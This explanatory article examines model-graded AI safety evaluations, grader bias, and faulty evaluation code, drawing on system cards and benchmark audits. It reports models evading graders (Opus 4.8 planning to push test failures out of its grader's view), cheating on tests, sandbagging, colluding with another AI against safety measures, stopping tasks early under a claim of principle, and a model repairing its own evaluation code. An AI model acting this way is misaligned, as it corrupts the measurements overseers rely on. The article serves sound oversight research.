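# Model-graded safety evaluations: when AI systems assess their own risks under time pressure

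## What model-graded safety evaluations are

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful, or tends to do it. Companies that build large language models run these tests before releasing a new model, and the results influence whether they release it and with what safeguards. In a model-graded safety evaluation, an AI model scores the results instead of a person or a fixed program. The scoring model is the grader, which many researchers call a "judge".

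Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers compare these results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. Other evaluations measure behaviour, such as whether the model deceives its users or takes risky steps that nobody asked for. Developers publish both kinds of result in a system card, a document covering a model's tests and the reasons for its release. For some models they also write a risk report, an argument about how much risk the model poses given its safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published one examining whether Claude Mythos Preview might act on its own in ways that lead to serious harm.

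### The stages of an evaluation

Developers begin by choosing a threat to test for. For example, a developer might fear that a model working as a software agent would switch off the tools people use to monitor it. The choice matters because a test for one threat gives little information about another, yet developers often have poor information when they choose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, acknowledges that the company has a limited understanding of who would carry out chemical or biological attacks and which abilities they would need, partly because it lacks access to restricted information.

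Someone then writes a task meant to bring out the feared behaviour. In the invented item, the model gets access to a company server and is asked to speed up a slow nightly job. The job is slow because a logging process records every command. According to a file on the server, nobody may stop the logging, but the model has the system permissions to do so. In a good run, the model leaves the logging alone and explains why the job cannot go much faster. In a bad run, it stops the logging, and in the worst runs it also tells the user that it found a clever optimisation.

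The task needs evaluation code, the software that sets up the server, runs the model, records what it does and computes the score. Ordinary bugs in this code can change the results. If the code copies the rule file onto the server a few seconds late, some runs test a model that never saw the rule. If the code counts a crashed run as a pass, an unstable server makes the model look safe.

The developer now runs the item many times, say 200, because a model's output varies from run to run. Each run leaves a transcript, which records the prompts and the model's outputs and actions. The developer also has to choose which version of the model to run. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots from different points in training, including "helpful-only" ones without the safety training, and based its assessment of dangerous capabilities on the highest score any snapshot achieved. Evaluation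 awareness and sandbagging can both make a run's results misleading. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it would in real use. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, which makes a capable model look weak.

The developer then gives each transcript to a model grader, with written instructions on what counts as a violation. A fixed program could check whether the logging process was still running at the end of each run, but it would miss a model that stopped the logging and restarted it later, and it could not judge whether the final message to the user was honest. Two measures describe the grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of truly bad transcripts that the grader flags, so a grader that catches six of every eight has a sensitivity of 75%. Specificity is the share of truly acceptable transcripts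 that it passes.

Suppose that 14 of the 200 runs crashed and that the grader flagged 6 of the remaining 186. The rate of bad behaviour is 3.2%. An analyst then looks at the six flagged runs and finds that the rule file arrived late in three of them. Those three are arguably invalid, so the analyst drops them, and the rate falls to 3 in 183, or 1.6%. Dropping them may well be right, but it halves the reported rate, and only someone who opens those three transcripts can tell whether the rule file really did arrive late.

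The report may contain only one sentence about this: the model interfered with monitoring in under 2% of runs, about as often as its predecessor. The people who decide on release read that sentence, or a summary of it, and are unlikely to ask about three discarded runs. At Anthropic, specialist teams write up the dangerous-capability results, an internal group called Alignment Stress Testing criticises their report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive make the final decision on which safeguards the model needs.

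### Why models took over the grading

Model grading as a named method dates from 2023. That year, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that strong models matched human preferences between chatbot answers over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several models that researchers have since trained only for grading. The 2023 figure measures agreement on which of two chat answers people prefer, so it is weak evidence that a grader can spot an agent that hides what it did.

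Safety testers adopted the method largely because there were too many transcripts for people to read. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the training process to look for warning signs. At five minutes each, 300,000 transcripts would take one person more than twelve years of full-time work to read. Anthropic instead had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarise the transcripts and then score each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Summarising also helps with length, since an agent's transcript can be far longer than a person can read attentively. But because the scores were based on the summaries, they could not reflect anything the summaries left out.

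The other large use of graders is the automated behavioural audit, in which one model stages many conversations with the model under test and a model scores them. The staging model, or auditor, can invent users, write instructions, fake the output of software tools and rewind a conversation to try another approach. Anthropic gave its auditor around 770 starting scenarios and ran each three times, which made about 2,400 investigations for each model it compared. An investigation can contain a few dozen conversations. The grader scored each investigation on more than twenty traits, from sycophancy to intent to sabotage, which produced roughly 50,000 scores per model. Paying people to produce these scores would be very expensive, and they would have to start again for the next model, which in the case of Opus 4.6 came about two months after its predecessor.

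### Who does the grading

How far a reader should trust a score depends partly on the relation between the grader and the model under test.

A fixed program is the simplest grader. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster, and the score is the speed-up, which a program can measure. This grading involves no judgement that could be biased, but the score still depends on the scaffold, meaning the tools and instructions around the model. Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well on this test when Anthropic replaced its standard scaffold with an experimental one.

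A model from another developer can grade what a program cannot. Anthropic partly used this arrangement when it compared Opus 4.6 with competitors' models on Petri, its open-source version of the behavioural audit. Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 each scored every transcript, and Anthropic averaged the three scores.

In most of Anthropic's own testing, the grader came from the same model family as the model being tested. Sonnet 4.5 reviewed the training transcripts, and a helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 set up and scored the main behavioural audit. Anthropic describes the risk that a Claude grader might, by accident or by intent, judge a transcript more kindly because it recognises another Claude model's idiosyncrasies.

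In self-grading, the model under test is also the grader. Two known tendencies make its grades suspect. Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own outputs higher than they deserve, by more than its general leniency would explain. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own, which can happen even when another model produced the action.

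Real evaluations mix these cases, sometimes within a single chart. Anthropic's main finding from the behavioural audit was that Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.5. The grader was a variant of Opus 4.5, so scoring Opus 4.5 came close to self-grading, while scoring Opus 4.6 was same-family grading. If the grader scores Opus 4.5's transcripts more leniently, Opus 4.5 looks too good and Opus 4.6 looks worse by comparison. If it is equally lenient with every Claude model, the comparison holds, but both models look safer than they are.

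### The Claude Opus 4.6 disclosure

The best-known admission that a model had helped to evaluate itself concerns a different part of the work. It appears in a single paragraph, section 1.2.4.4, of Anthropic's 212-page system card for Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations rely increasingly on its own models. Under time pressure, staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively through Claude Code (a tool in which the model reads, edits and runs software) to debug the code for its own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems.

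In the invented logging item, this would mean that the model under test repairs the code that delivers the rule file, and perhaps also recommends which flagged runs to discard. Anthropic warned that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Such a model could make a small change that causes crashed runs to count as passes. The change would look like routine maintenance, and a tired engineer with a launch date might approve it in seconds.

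Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was small in this case. It considers models trained by its current standard methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own. It had also found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6, although that finding is partly based on the evaluations in question. The company warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, its own teams and others like them "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", or rely on a model for work that affects whether a test is sound. Anthropic wrote that it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but did not name any.

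Anthropic did not say in the paragraph which evaluations' code the model had worked on, how many changes it had made or who had reviewed them. Older Claude models did the scoring in the main behavioural tests, so this was not self-grading in the strict sense. But a fault in the evaluation code can corrupt the score whichever model does the grading, so a reader who checked only which model that was would miss the problem.

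Scoring errors of that kind can survive a developer's checks and get published. By 6 March 2026, when Anthropic issued a revision of its *System Card* (2026) that left that paragraph unchanged, it had corrected several scores because a better method of detecting cheating had caught cases the earlier one missed. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, three more answers turned out to be illegitimate, and the best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. These were tiny corrections to capability scores, and Anthropic attributed them to gaps in its earlier detection software, without suggesting that the model had interfered.

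One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, published on 10 February, is that the model could not undermine the assessment of its own alignment. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. In its September 2026 system card for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" rather than "very low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

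### First reactions

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst and forecaster, singled out the paragraph soon after the release. He objected that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluation, and that outside testers had too little time to do anything meaningful. He called for independent third-party evaluators with real authority, some with security clearance to see classified intelligence on biological threats. He gave Anthropic credit for publishing this level of detail, which he thought most companies would not do, but he did not think disclosure could replace oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Wildeford's posts and agreed with them in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the first part of a review in his newsletter.

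Mowshowitz made the broader charge that most of the system card was Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. He expected that he would have been fine with the release of Opus 4.6 if Anthropic had tested it properly. He worried about the next large step, because he no longer trusted the company's procedures to find the information that would justify stopping a dangerous release. He too praised the disclosure, calling the card far better than anything from Anthropic's competitors, and noted that he criticised Anthropic more than he would have if it had tested or published less.

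The charge about supervision is too sweeping. Anthropic's evidence also included trials with human participants, expert testers and outside organisations, and its staff read many of the transcripts that scored badly. Mowshowitz himself, in the second part of the review, quotes a check for sandbagging in which Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 transcripts and a researcher then reviewed the grader's responses wherever its scores raised suspicion. This human supervision was limited because people reviewed what the grader flagged, so nobody would have seen a transcript it wrongly passed unless another check caught it.

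### Questions for the reader of a system card

Anyone who has to rely on or write such a document faces a series of questions, which roughly follow the order of the work.

1. Which parts of the evaluation did the model do? "Claude evaluated Claude" could mean writing tasks, repairing code, scoring transcripts or drafting the report, and each calls for a different check.
2. Do the evaluation code and the scoring rules work as intended? In the logging item, this means finding the late rule file before it affects the result.
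3. How often is the grader wrong, and in which direction?
4. Is it more lenient towards its own work, or towards work from its own family, than towards anyone else's?
5. What does a clean result show, given that the model may have recognised the test or underperformed on purpose?
6. What did haste remove? Even the number of runs can shrink: *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes a test planned for ten trials in which three fail, the launch is waiting, and the developer reports five.
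7. Did an outside evaluator, meaning a person or body that the developer does not employ, check any of this, and was that evaluator independent in practice?
8. What outside evaluation do laws and the developer's own pledges require?
9. How much of the release decision can the results then support?

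## Finding out which parts of the evaluation the model did

Developers rarely state in one place how much of an evaluation a model carried out. The details are scattered across method paragraphs, footnotes and figure captions, often dozens of pages apart. The reader has to collect them, which is easier with an inventory that has one row for each stage of the work. Each row records who did the work, what the developer disclosed about it, and how a fault there would affect the conclusion.

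### Building the inventory

The easiest method is to start from a conclusion and trace the evidence behind it. Anthropic concludes in its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model improves on its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most measures of alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what the company intends. Much of the evidence comes from the automated behavioural audit, so the reader needs to know which model scored the audit, which model staged it and who wrote the scenarios. Searching the system card for "judge", "grader", "scored by" and the names of other models turns up most of the answers.

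Where the developer does not say who did a piece of work, the entry should read "not stated". The model under test may have done it, since the Opus 4.6 disclosure showed that staff may hand even the repair of test code to that model.

Here is the inventory for the Opus 4.8 card.

| Stage | Who did the work | What Anthropic disclosed | What a fault would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing threats and thresholds | Anthropic | Stated, including a reworded threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Nobody tests for the missing danger, and no result reveals the gap |
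| Writing the audit scenarios | Mostly people; an automated screen helped pick 23 real work sessions | Stated; the list is "largely-handwritten" | Scenarios that never tempt the model produce good scores |
| Writing and repairing the evaluation code | Not stated | No section on it, unlike the Opus 4.6 card | Any score could be wrong, whichever model did the grading |
| Playing the users and tools in the audit | Claude Mythos Preview and a helpful-only Opus 4.7 | Stated | Weak or implausible pressure hides bad behaviour |
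| Scoring the audit | An unnamed judge, or the same two models | Main text and captions differ | Missed violations make the model look safer |
| Scoring adherence to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave | Opus 4.7 | Stated, with a warning that scores may inherit the grader's biases | The model scores well because it reasons as its grader does |
| Screening transcripts from training | Opus 4.7 summarised and scored them; researchers reviewed summaries and related transcripts | Stated, without the number the researchers read | Behaviour missing from a summary may never reach a researcher |
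| Monitoring staff use of the model | An automated system | Details are in a separate risk document on Mythos Preview | Misbehaviour in real work goes unnoticed |
| Testing attacks on a model that browses the web | Professional testers devised the attacks; a program checked whether they worked | Stated | A bug miscounts successful attacks |
| Outside testing | Several organisations, among them the UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Named; some methods are in other papers | An error removes the main check on the in-house results |
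| Writing up the dangerous-capability results | Anthropic's subject experts | Stated, with no mention of whether a model helped | A sound result reaches the decision-maker in misleading form |
| Reviewing the alignment chapter | Mythos Preview | Prompt, review and reply published | An omission survives into print |
| Ruling on the risk | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Stated | The ruling inherits every earlier fault |

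Opus 4.8 does not appear in the second column, so based on what Anthropic disclosed, it avoided self-grading. The row on evaluation code is less certain, because the card does not make clear whether Opus 4.8 was used on its own test code. Anthropic's staff made substantial use of early versions of Opus 4.8 before its release, and similar staff use is how Opus 4.6 came to be used on its own test code.

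Mythos Preview staged half of the audit, scored at least some of it if the captions are right, and then reviewed the chapter that reports the results. If it fails to recognise some kind of deception, its review is unlikely to catch what the audit missed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, raises the broader concern that the evaluators' agreement may reflect shared assumptions, since they came largely from one model family. The essay argues that Anthropic states some verdicts more confidently than its methods warrant, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

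An inventory should also record how much of the transcript the grader saw, because the entry "graded by a model" doesn't show whether the model being graded could push failures out of the grader's view. While monitoring staff use, Anthropic caught Opus 4.8 exploiting this kind of limit. A model grader was supposed to stop Opus 4.8 from ending a task too early, but it saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. When the grader kept finding evidence of failed tests, Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the messages. It decided that the grader was wrong, and planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to generate enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of view. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare.

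### How the automated behavioural audit works

Much of the evidence comes from the audit, in which each investigation begins with a short description of a scenario. For the logging task described earlier, the description might be that the target (the model under test) works as an agent on a company server and could speed up a job by switching off the log of its own commands. Anthropic's list of about 1,300 descriptions covers attempts at misuse, opportunities for the target to misbehave, and ordinary requests.

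A second model, the investigator, builds a setting from the description and plays both the user and the software tools. For example, when the target tries to read the rule file, the investigator writes the file's contents. It can also write messages as the target. In the logging case, it might insert a turn in which the target has already agreed to stop the log, then see whether the target goes on to stop it. To make the setting and messages plausible, the investigator can consult a fixed library of material on AI safety, recent news and how Anthropic's staff use Claude.

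A capable model may notice that a made-up tool, such as a server, doesn't behave like a real one. When Anthropic audited Mythos Preview, it therefore let the investigator connect the target to a real computer isolated from other systems. Some of these sessions use a simple desktop. Others use Claude Code, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's internal software and the start of a real staff session. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic added the 23 sessions in the table, which an automated screen had judged to be especially good opportunities to subvert the company and its safety work.

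A model then scores the finished investigation on several dozen traits, with a maximum score of 10 for each. Anthropic ran the scenarios once with each of its two investigators, for a total of about 2,600 investigations of each model it compared, and averaged the scores.

It is unclear which model did the scoring. In the main text, Anthropic writes that a separate judge model reviews the target's behaviour. According to the captions under the results, each investigator model conducted and scored its own investigations. These statements could both be true if a fresh copy of each investigator did the judging. The LessWrong essay gives a third reading, in which one of the two models investigated and the other scored.

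The card doesn't say which arrangement Anthropic used, though one sentence would have been enough, and each has different weaknesses. If each model scored the sessions it had staged, Anthropic has two complete audits, and the Opus 4.7 audit would still work if Mythos Preview had a blind spot. If one model staged every session and the other scored them all, a blind spot in either would affect every result. If an unnamed third judge scored the sessions, its leniency would affect all 2,600 investigations.

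Anthropic reports that the two investigators generally agreed, and that switching between them never turned a significant result in favour of one model into a significant result against it. This is reassuring about the direction of the comparisons, but some differences may have been significant with only one investigator. Both investigators are also Claude models.

Averaging can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose a harmless investigation scores 1, and 13 of the 2,600 score 10 because the target did something terrible. The average rises from 1 to 1.045, which nobody would notice on a chart. People therefore have to read the worst transcripts, whatever the average.

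For the alignment assessment as a whole, Anthropic's experts inspected "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts, sampled in various ways, and the work took them over a hundred hours. At five minutes per transcript, a hundred hours is enough for 1,200. The assessment generated tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts, not counting those from training, so people saw a small share. How they chose that share matters because reviewers can find violations the grader missed by randomly sampling the transcripts it passed, but not by reading the ones it flagged.

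Reading more does not help with situations that the scenarios leave out. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught the recent incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It also describes the audit's coverage of very long tasks and of settings with many agents as relatively thin. The company has since added measures of motivated reasoning and of attempts to escape a test environment. These gaps belong in the inventory's row on scenarios.

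### Petri, the public version

Petri, the open-source version of the audit, lets outsiders test models from any developer. Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, now maintains it in place of Anthropic. Petri had reached version 3.0 by May 2026.

For the Opus 4.8 card, Meridian and the UK AI Security Institute ran the comparison with other companies' models. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acted as investigators. The same two models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored every transcript, and the published score is the average of their scores. The run used 346 scenarios, about a quarter of the number in Anthropic's own audit, all with simulated users and tools. Anthropic notes that the lack of real tools makes it especially hard for the investigator to simulate realistic interactions.

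Opus 4.8 scored as the best-aligned publicly accessible model on nearly all six measures. This partly answers the worry about a single model family, because two of the three graders came from competitors and another organisation ran the test. However, the scenarios were fewer and simpler, and one grader was still a Claude model. Publishing the three graders' scores separately would show whether the Claude grader favoured the Claude models.

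The human check on this run was what Anthropic calls a "light qualitative inspection", in which Meridian and the Institute found one clear case of seriously worrying behaviour towards AI safety measures. In that case, Opus 4.8 had followed another AI system's instructions to take part.

### Claude's review of the assessment

Since the card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic has asked a Claude model to review the card's alignment chapter before publication. For Opus 4.8 the reviewer was Mythos Preview. It received a near-final draft and access to many of the company's internal chat channels, including the vast majority of the staff's discussion of the assessment. It could also have other AI agents look into particular points. Anthropic asked it to compare the draft with those discussions and say whether the chapter misrepresented anything material or left out important concerns.

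The prompt contained an extra instruction to avoid discussion of earlier reviews. Anthropic found that without it, the model came across its own review of the Opus 4.7 chapter and by default wrote a very similar one instead of starting afresh. A fluent and plausible review can therefore involve very little checking, and the reader could not tell from the text alone.

Mythos Preview judged the chapter "a broadly accurate and candid summary" and reported no false statements or bad-faith omissions. In roughly one training episode in 1,000, Anthropic had found Opus 4.8 guessing at what would please a grader, even where that differed from what the task was meant to achieve. The company had concluded that this did not affect the model's outward behaviour. Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, in which a model behaves well during training for the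 sake of the score. Its review also included requests for the chapter to connect two sets of evidence about Opus 4.8's habit of stopping early and presenting this as a matter of principle, and for staff to confirm that a claim about behaviour late in training reflected a check of the version they would release.

In its reply, Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming. The reply did not address the other two points.

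The review of Opus 4.7 was more pointed, judging by longform.social's summary of the system card, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Mythos Preview wrote that staff had put the assessment together under time pressure and that the evidence from internal use was thinner than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed. It has continued the practice, and its June card for Claude Sonnet 5 and later cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 include a section with the same title.

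A review of this kind can reveal a gap between what staff discuss in private and what they publish. An outside reader can't find such a gap, and a human reviewer might need weeks to read the same messages. But if nobody at the company noticed that a bug had spoiled a test, there would be no message about it for the reviewer to find. The developer also chooses the reviewer, writes its instructions and decides what to publish. A developer could test how well such a review works by planting a few false statements and omissions in a draft and counting how many the reviewer finds. Anthropic's account of the Opus 4.8 review includes no such count.

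### When judgement replaces the test

In some rows of an inventory, people's opinions have replaced a score. This tends to happen when a test saturates, meaning models do so well on it that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones.

The February 2026 ruling on Opus 4.6 and automated AI research is a clear example. The threshold was a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. A model that fails the company's short research tasks cannot do that job, so a low score rules the danger out, but a high score is inconclusive because a model might manage every short task and still be unable to work sensibly for weeks. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" the levels the company had set in advance for ruling the danger out. It then relied mainly on qualitative impressions of how well the model handled long, complex work and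 on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 respondents believed that the model could fully automate such a role, even with the tools and methods they expected in the near future.

People who use a model every day know things about it that no benchmark measures, and the threshold was very high. But there were only 16 respondents. Even if they had been a random sample of the staff, a result of zero would be compatible with up to about 17% of the staff thinking otherwise. They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. To judge a survey like this, a reader needs to know the exact question, how the company chose the respondents, and whether they answered before seeing the test scores.

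Anthropic recognised the problem and had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its own policy would not depend on such a subjective judgement.

The next ruling depended even more on judgement. By April 2026, the threshold had changed to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the earlier trend, and Anthropic had to decide whether AI-assisted research was the cause. It attributed the gains to other factors and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

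Anthropic argued that its existing risk assessment still applied to Opus 4.8 because the model's abilities lay between those of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The LessWrong essay objects that an overall ranking can hide exceptions. Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview in two of the biological tests, and Anthropic discounted both results. Such rankings can also determine how much testing takes place. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic explains that it may skip uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, if the model does not advance the frontier. A mistaken ranking could therefore lead Anthropic to skip the trials most likely to reveal the mistake.

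When judgement overrides a score, the inventory should record whether it raised or lowered the assessed risk. In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training took a test of running online influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. It had also judged Opus 4.6 to be further from the threshold than its scores suggested. Both judgements may well be right, but tests can't stop a release if the developer sets them aside whenever the results are alarming.

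### Checking which model gave the answers

The Fable 5.1 card shows why an inventory also needs to record which model responded to the test prompts. Fable 5.1 has filters that detect risky requests about cybersecurity or biology and pass them to an older model. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave these filters on.

Gray Swan, a security-testing company, measured how often attackers could hijack the model during programming work by hiding instructions in the material it read. The attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of the attacks on those succeeded. Anthropic disclosed this next to the results. The 9.26% is a fair measure for a customer who uses the product with its filters on, but readers can learn very little from it about Fable 5.1 itself.

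Gray Swan also found a mistake in its tests for earlier cards. Some results were labeled "without thinking", which means the model answers without first reasoning at length. But a default setting had changed, so reasoning was on in the runs with Claude 5 models.

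## Checking the test code and the scoring rules

The changed default setting that mislabelled Gray Swan's results is a typical fault in evaluation code. The software kept running and the scores looked plausible, so no one had reason to look for a mistake. Finding such a fault requires checking the code and the transcripts, because it can't be detected from the scores alone.

### How a fault changes the result

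*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound test result. The model must succeed at the task exactly when it has the ability being tested, and the code must report success exactly when the model succeeds.

A broken tool violates the first condition. Suppose a task requires the model to search a set of files, but the search tool always returns an error. The model fails and scores zero, just as a model without the ability would. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from several testing organisations. Adding missing tools frequently improved performance by more than 10%, and a scoring bug in one set of software tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some tests also score a refusal as a failure, so a model that declines a dangerous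 task looks unable to do it.

A wrong answer key violates the second condition because the code then rejects correct work. Scoring code that never runs violates it too. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found an example on a public leaderboard for AI agents. In the test, an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer, and the code scores the conversation only once it has formally ended. One general-purpose agent often closed its conversations in a way that did not count as an ending, so the code scored only 51% of its runs and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu scored the unscored runs under the same rules, the agent's success rate on the tasks that use the database rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap with an agent built specially for the test.

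*Position* (2026), a paper on lessons from building an evaluation system, describes another fault, a mismatch between two parts of the software that made every script failure count as a success. Neither ordinary software tests nor checking the output revealed the problem, and the developers found it only by examining the database.

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced a similar error to how two pieces of software interacted. To determine the correct result, the scoring function ran the reference solution in the same database the agent had used, and left its changes there. This didn't affect the benchmark's own software, which had already recorded the agent's result. But Chen's added software read the database afterwards, so it checked the reference solution instead of the agent's work. It reported a success rate of 94.3% when the correct rate was 65.5%, and fixing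 the error changed which agent ranked first.

In the invented logging item, a dropped error could hide the behaviour the test is meant to detect. If stopping the logging process makes the server unstable, the model may have caused some of the 14 crashes by doing what the rules forbid. Counting the crashes as safe lowers the violation rate from 3.2% to 3%. If all 14 were violations, the true rate is 10%.

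### Which errors are dangerous

How much a fault matters can depend on the kind of test. The dangerous error in a capability test is a score that is too low, because a model that wrongly falls short of the threshold may be released to the public without the safeguards it needs. In a behaviour test, the danger is that the code misses a violation or that the model never had a real chance to commit one.

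| Fault | Effect in a capability test | Effect in a behaviour test |
|---|---|---|
| A tool does not work | The model looks weaker: dangerous | The model may be unable to misbehave, so it looks safer: dangerous |
| The code stores an unscored run as zero | The model looks weaker: dangerous | The run counts as free of violations: dangerous |
| The answer key or scoring rule is too strict | The model looks weaker: dangerous | The code flags acceptable conduct: a false alarm |
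| The code records a failed run as a success | The model looks stronger: a false alarm | The run counts as safe: dangerous |

Zero is a bad default for an unscored run because it makes the model look safer in both kinds of test. Liu recommends reporting the share of runs the code scored with every result, and counting the rest separately. A reader who saw "30% success, 51% of runs scored" would have known to be careful.

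False alarms waste time and may delay a release for no reason. They can also be dangerous when the developer compares two models, because a large advance in the new model can look small if a fault inflated the previous model's capability score.

### How the scoring rule changed METR's result

Even when the code works as intended, somebody has to decide what counts as a success. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this differs from how long the model can keep running.

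The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model's time horizon depended on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
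| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite would take a person 16 hours or more. A few disputed runs on long tasks can therefore change the estimate a lot.

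METR's standard rule makes sense for someone who wants to know how much work the model can do legitimately. But it can understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. The corrected BrowseComp scores for Opus 4.6 provide some evidence of this. For the best single-agent score, Anthropic marked the newly detected "unintended solutions" as wrong without rerunning the problems. For the multi-agent score, it removed the leaks and reran the 11 affected problems, and eight answers were still correct. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the multi-agent score by nearly four times as much.

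Counting cheating as success can overstate a model's ability to do the task, because finding a bug in a test is a different skill. That skill may be worrying in itself, so it deserves a separate line in the report.

METR ran the test to help judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model would not, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

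A developer who chooses the scoring rule after seeing three such numbers can choose the rule that gives the result it wants. It should write the rule down before the run, then also publish the results under the alternative rules, as METR did. The same record should include the task instructions, because METR believes their exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### Flawed tests made by people

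People also write faulty tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three experts had checked each problem. The company has used this kind of test to track capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, which is its policy on dangerous capabilities.

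In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases. The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the description. One test tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, so a model that fixed the problem but gave its function another name would fail.

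OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. The true share may well be higher, because the audit skipped the problems that o3 reliably passed, which is where one would expect to find tests that accept wrong answers.

Some scores were also too high, because models had seen the material in training. Every model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The benchmark could therefore understate one model's ability and overstate another's.

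OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. It estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for further review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, and human engineers found 249. The biggest difference concerned tests that let incomplete work pass, which is the dangerous kind of mistake in a behaviour test. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with only 4.1% in the agent review.

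*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an outside audit, reports that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The engineers' higher figure of 34.1% covers all broken tasks, including the 9.4% with weak tests, which can still be easy to pass. Without those tasks, the engineers' figure falls to 24.7%, just above the audit's range.

Checking tests this thoroughly takes a lot of time. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If each review took an hour, that is about nine months of full-time work for one person, not counting the 445 tasks that the filter passed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, a 2026 paper on automated auditing, argues that a single round of human review isn't enough over the life of a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified supports this, since its flaws remained after three expert reviews of each problem.

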